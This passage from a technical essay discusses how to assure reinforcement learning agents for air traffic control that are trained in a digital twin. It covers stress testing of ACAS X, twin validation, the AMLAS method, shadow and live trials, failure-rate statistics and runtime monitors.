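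Using too many features would leave most boxes empty. Six features with ten ranges each make a million boxes, which a large archive might fill reasonably well, but ten features make ten billion. With too few features, a box may mix situations in which the twin is right with others in which it is wrong.

For the transfer claim, the second simulator should come from a different team and use different equations and data. BADA would be a poor choice for London, because the twin's predictor is built on it. Suppose an agent loses separation once per 1,000 hours in the twin and 20 times per 1,000 hours in the second simulator. This shows that the agent's safety depends on something the two simulate differently, but not which simulator is wrong. Similar results are weaker evidence, since both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as the reactions of neighbouring controllers.

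### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random testing is a slow way to check stability, because a good agent fails rarely. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for failures instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that many failures come from a sequence of interactions between a system and its surroundings, so analysts have to search the two in combination. The method works as follows:

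1. Engineers put the system under test and its surroundings in one simulator.
2. They decide which disturbances can vary, such as pilots' manoeuvres, and how likely each is.
3. A search algorithm chooses the disturbances at every step of a run and receives a score at the end.
4. It repeats this thousands of times, concentrating on choices that led to high scores.
5. It returns the highest-scoring run, which engineers can replay and study.

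For a run of T steps, the score is roughly

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + (R if the system failed, or −d if it did not).

Here p is the likelihood of the disturbances at each step, R is a large bonus and d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole run, so runs with likely disturbances score higher than runs with unlikely ones. The distance term gives the algorithm a measure of how close it is getting to a failure.

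Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, an onboard aircraft system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) explains that ACAS X is based on a mathematical model of collision avoidance as a decision problem. Its developers optimised its advice on such a model. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, one of those developers, also tested it on several sets of simulated encounters. In the three sets that Lee and colleagues report, it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. Testing on several models therefore confirmed that ACAS X was safer, but the size of the benefit depended on the model.

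The stress tests searched for remaining failures. A near collision meant two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. These figures are not failure rates, because the encounters began in dangerous positions and the algorithm searched for ways to cause a collision. In many of the runs it found, pilots made manoeuvres that almost never happen.

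One of the failures, in a type of three-aircraft encounter, shows what joint testing can reveal. Each pair of aircraft exchanged messages to decide which would climb and which would descend. All three received conflicting messages, and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem, which suggests that the search finds real weaknesses.

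In the other example, which involved TCAS, two aircraft were approaching almost head-on at nearly the same height, and TCAS issued its advice just as they crossed in height. By the time the pilots responded, the advice was bringing the aircraft closer together. TCAS reversed it, but the delay spoiled the new advice too, and the aircraft crossed in height three times before the near collision. This closely resembles the earlier toy example, in which corrections arrive one cycle late, but airliners actually carried TCAS.

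Lee and colleagues had only a compiled copy of ACAS X and could not see its internal state, so assessors could use the method without access to an agent's code. In the London twin, the algorithm might vary wind, pilots' response times, descent rates and missing radar reports. It might find that an agent loses separation when two pilots respond 12 seconds late in a strong tailwind.

Lee and colleagues write that when a search finds no failure, either no near collision was reachable or the algorithm missed it, so the result proves little. The results also depend on the simulator, which in this case had perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. An error in the twin can hide a failure from this search as easily as from any other test.

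### Judging a twin by the agent it trains

The partners in ASIMOV, a European research project, faced the same problem with other machines. They wanted to train reinforcement learning agents in digital twins and then use them on the physical systems. One agent would correct the focus errors of an electron microscope, and another would choose test scenarios for an unmanned utility vehicle. *Digital Twin Validation* (2024) reviews methods that divide a model into parts and validate each one. Wild, Hajnorouzi and colleagues find these methods useful for organising the work, but object that the methods include no argument for why the whole is valid when its parts are.

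Wild and colleagues propose judging a digital twin partly by how well an agent trained in it performs. Engineers train the agent only in the twin, run it on the real machine and compare the outcome with what an expert would achieve. If the agent does well, the twin was good enough to train it, even if some of the twin's outputs look wrong. If the agent does badly, the fault could lie in either the twin or the agent, so they conclude that this test can prove a twin valid but not invalid.

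Even a successful test shows only that the twin was good enough for one agent on the tasks tested. Another agent might rely on a part of the twin that the first never used. The test is therefore good evidence for a pairing case but rather weak evidence for the twin's own module.

The engineers could also compare the agent's individual steps with an expert's, but Wild and colleagues warn that experts may reject a good strategy because it is unfamiliar. They cite move 37 by DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which expert commentators took for a mistake. Air traffic instructors could make the same error, but an instructor who objects to an unusual clearance may also have spotted a real danger, as happened with Hawk. Assessors should therefore investigate disagreements instead of automatically siding with the agent or the expert.

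ASIMOV's other test doesn't require a real machine. Engineers take an agent trained in one twin, run it in slightly different twins and average its scores. This helps them find agents that have adapted to the peculiarities of a single twin, but all the twins may share an error if they come from the same original model.

For safety, Wild and colleagues want the twin's predictions to be conservative, which matters more than accuracy. They could not name a good measure of how conservative the predictions are, because checking might require causing a near-crash or damaging equipment worth millions.

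### York's methods

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a detailed method for building an assurance case for a learned component. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces an argument and evidence, and developers return to an earlier stage after a failure.

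AMLAS was designed for models that learn from fixed sets of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for agents that learn by trial and reward. The biggest change is to the data stage, because an agent's data come from a simulator and depend on what the agent does. The simulator must reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment, and its inputs to the agent must resemble those the agent will receive in service. The developers write plans for training and internal testing, which replace the fixed datasets. An independent team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see.

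The paper's worked example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The results were:

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | General verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones (steps) | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

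The agent passed its developers' tests and the general verification, but failed two requirements when the independent team started it close to the obstacle. This is a good argument for letting people other than the developers choose some of the tests.

With 250 trials, an agent whose true rate is 60% could easily score 57.6%, so the longer time in unsafe zones is the more convincing failure. The original requirement was that the vehicle should never spend more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone. An average of 15.9 doesn't show that the vehicle met this limit, since it could have spent 40 steps in one on some journeys.

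Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so their example has no gap between simulation and reality. They leave to future work the evidence needed to move from a simulator to a physical robot. Their method puts the simulator inside the agent's assurance case, which is a form of joint assurance, but it has no separate step for checking whether the trained agent relies on the simulator's errors. The coverage and transfer claims would supply that step and would fit naturally into the verification stage.

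York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its environment. It starts from the operating context and the dangerous situations that could arise there, and it also addresses what happens when the system leaves the conditions its designers planned for. AMLAS assumes its safety requirements are correct, so developers have to justify them in the larger safety case. For an airspace agent, developers could use SACE to derive requirements for the sector, the adapted AMLAS to show that the agent meets them, and the five pairing claims to justify using one twin's results.

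### What a shadow trial can show

A shadow trial is the safest way to start testing whether the agent behaves in reality as it does in the twin. It can show whether the agent copes with late or missing radar reports, whether it produces instructions in time and whether live traffic stays within the twin's domain. It also records the instructions the agent would have given, so assessors can repeat the coverage check with real situations. According to Keane and colleagues, live operation would use weather forecasts, whereas historical simulations can use wind data that analysts have since corrected. A shadow trial would therefore test the agent with the less accurate wind data it would have to use in service.

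But because the aircraft follow a human controller's instructions, the trial does not test feedback, meaning how the agent's own actions change the traffic it has to handle next. Suppose the agent wants to turn an aircraft left and the controller tells it to climb instead. On the next radar cycle, the agent sees a climbing aircraft and has to make a new plan. Nobody learns whether the left turn would have worked, or what the agent would have done afterwards.

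Long sequences of the agent's own decisions therefore become rare. If the agent agrees with the controller on 90% of instructions, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that it agrees on 20 in a row is

0.9²⁰ = 0.12, or 12%.

A fault that builds up over 20 instructions would usually be interrupted before anyone saw it. The controller also keeps the traffic orderly, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

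Assessors can recover some of this information by copying the live situation into the twin at each disagreement and letting the agent continue there. These runs are more realistic than invented scenarios because they start from real traffic. From then on, though, the twin simulates how pilots and aircraft respond, so the test is again subject to the twin's errors.

### Why rare failures need 300,000 hours

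Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ an hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, an assessor needs a failure-free test long enough to make this probability 5% or less:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, which gives T ≥ 3.0/λ.

For a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, T is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation in one sector. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours.

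At 50 times real speed, one copy of the London twin could simulate 300,000 hours in about 250 days, and 100 copies could do it in two and a half days. This would set a tight limit on the failure rate in the twin, but it would not measure the twin's errors, however many copies ran. A shadow trial in 20 sectors would take 20 months to collect the same number of hours. Because a dangerous instruction has no consequences in a shadow trial, assessors would have to judge which ones would have led to a loss of separation.

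*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* uses three half-hour runs for its graded assessments, which by this measure is a very small sample. If an agent had no losses of separation in those 90 minutes, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would still be two losses an hour. The instructors learn much more than this because they also judge the agent's technique, which is the best way to make up for the small sample. Assessors can count poor clearances, which are far more common than losses of separation, but they then have to show how often a poor clearance leads to a loss of separation.

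### Limited live trials and monitors

Only a live trial can show how real pilots respond to the agent. A cautious trial might begin in a quiet sector at night, with the agent keeping aircraft at least 8 nautical miles apart and a controller approving each instruction. The organisers could allow more traffic or more types of instruction once the agent had met criteria set in advance.

The controller's interventions make the results harder to interpret, because when a controller cancels an instruction, nobody knows whether it would have caused a loss of separation. Assessors could continue the run in the twin to find out, as in a shadow trial, or count every intervention as a failure. The second option is safer, but it penalises the agent when a nervous controller cancels instructions that were safe.

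During a live trial, a monitor has to detect when the pair leaves its validated domain. It could make several checks on every radar cycle:

- Inputs: are the aircraft types, heights, speeds and weather within the validated range?
- Freshness: have the data arrived on time? Keane and colleagues propose a warning when the lag exceeds a threshold.
- Predictions: did aircraft go where the twin predicted a minute ago?
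- Instructions: is the agent giving combinations of clearances that the coverage check did not include?

Checking each input separately can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. For the utility vehicle in ASIMOV, engineers measure novelty with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a scenario and then reconstructs it. The network reconstructs scenarios well if they resemble its training examples, so a large error indicates a scenario unlike them. A monitor could use the same technique on live traffic.

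Checking predictions is the most direct test of the twin, but the result always comes late. A monitor that waits for five bad predictions in a row takes 30 seconds to raise an alarm. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 400 knots, get 6.7 nautical miles closer, more than the separation standard. The alarm must therefore come while the aircraft are still far enough apart for a controller to understand the situation and act.

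A more sensitive monitor gives more false alarms. With 600 radar cycles an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per cycle would interrupt the controller about once every 100 minutes, which might be often enough for people to start ignoring the alarms.

The system could also override the agent instead of handing control back. Imrie and colleagues mention a safeguard that replaces the agent's action with a predefined one that engineers know is safe. This works well for a delivery vehicle, which can usually stop. Aircraft in flight don't have that option, and an instruction that is safe for one aircraft on its own may put it in the path of another.

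A good monitor can also reduce the hours of testing. Suppose the agent creates a dangerous situation less than once in 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of them. Together they would fail less than once in 100,000 hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous situation would support the first figure with 95% confidence, and 300 staged dangerous situations, all caught by the monitor, would support the second with the same confidence. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the monitor does not tend to fail when the agent does. If both use the twin's trajectory predictor, the same wrong prediction could cause the agent to create a dangerous situation and the monitor to miss it.

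### Thirty combinations or eight components

The main objection to joint assurance is the amount of work it takes. With five agents, three versions of the twin and two sectors, joint assurance has to cover 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. Separate assurance covers eight components, the five agents and the three versions of the twin.

A modular case avoids most of the extra work. Suppose that assuring one component takes 100 working days and a pairing case takes 10. These figures are invented, but they show how the costs compare:

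| Approach | Calculation | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assurance only | 8 × 100 | 800 |
| Eight modules and 30 pairing cases | 8 × 100 + 30 × 10 | 1,100 |
| Thirty complete joint cases | 30 × (100 + 100 + 10) | 6,300 |

With modules, joint assurance costs 38% more than separate assurance, while starting again for each combination costs nearly eight times as much. In practice the difference would probably be smaller because developers retire old versions of the twin. If only the latest version is in use, ten combinations remain.

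The saving depends on keeping the pairing cases small. Developers can automate much of the testing for coverage, transfer and stability, so they could run those tests overnight for every combination. Live evidence is far more expensive, but it is mainly about the agent and the sector. If the agent doesn't use the twin in operation, a record of its decisions in real traffic remains valid when the twin changes. Assessors can simulate the same traffic in the new version and compare the results with that record.

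How much evidence the pairing case needs should also depend on its use. The coverage check and a second simulator would probably be enough for choosing which agent to develop further, but an agent that will direct real aircraft needs evidence for all five claims.

### Reusing results after an update

A joint case applies to named versions, so the developers need rules for what to repeat when one changes. A reasonable starting point would be:

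| Change | What to repeat | Results that still count |
|---|---|---|
| New weather or traffic data | The monitor's domain check | All, while the data stay in the domain |
| Refitted descent curves in the twin | The twin's descent tests, and the coverage, transfer and stability tests for every agent | Data and interface tests, and live records of agents that don't use the twin's predictions |
| One new rule in a rules-based agent | Tests of that rule, and the pairing tests | The twin's module |
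| A retrained neural network | The agent's module and all its pairing tests | The twin's module |
| A new sector | The twin's tests for that sector, and the pairing tests | Tests of parts that do not depend on the sector |

To justify reusing more than this, the developers have to show that the update made little difference. For the twin, comparing the old and new versions is easier than showing that either matches reality, because both are programs and engineers can run them in any situation, including those that no controller ever created. If the old version's position error was below 0.5 nautical miles and the two versions' predicted positions never differ by more than 0.05, the new version's error is below 0.55. The earlier contract requires a predicted separation of 6.5 miles, so the true separation would still be at least 5.4.

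It is difficult to show that something "never" happens, because engineers can compare only the cases they run. Lee and colleagues developed a differential form of stress testing that helps by running two systems side by side and searching for likely situations in which one fails and the other does not. In 2,700 encounters, the algorithm found 28 runs in which ACAS X allowed a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tended to give its advice later, which reduced needless alerts but sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. Comparing only average safety would have hidden this weakness. Developers could run the same search on two versions of an agent, or on one agent in two versions of the twin.

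If a retrained agent gives the same instruction as the old one in 300,000 randomly chosen situations, an assessor can be 95% confident that the two differ in fewer than 1 in 100,000. At one decision per radar cycle, that still allows a different decision about every 167 hours. One different instruction can lead to traffic situations that the old agent never encountered, so the assessor should also run the new agent in a closed loop and check its coverage again.

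A twin that adjusts itself to live data needs a different rule, because developers cannot repeat the tests after every adjustment. Wild and colleagues divide such a twin into a model with adjustable settings and a second model that adjusts them. Developers could state a permitted range for the settings, test the agent throughout that range and require a re-check if a setting leaves it. They would also have to assure the second model, because it could otherwise fit the settings to bad data from a faulty sensor.

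Wild and colleagues also ask whether a correction for one machine could have "ripple down effects" on twins that had previously worked. The same problem could affect agents in the London twin. If the developers correct a descent curve because Hawk's tests revealed an error, Falcon's results may change too, even though nobody has changed Falcon.
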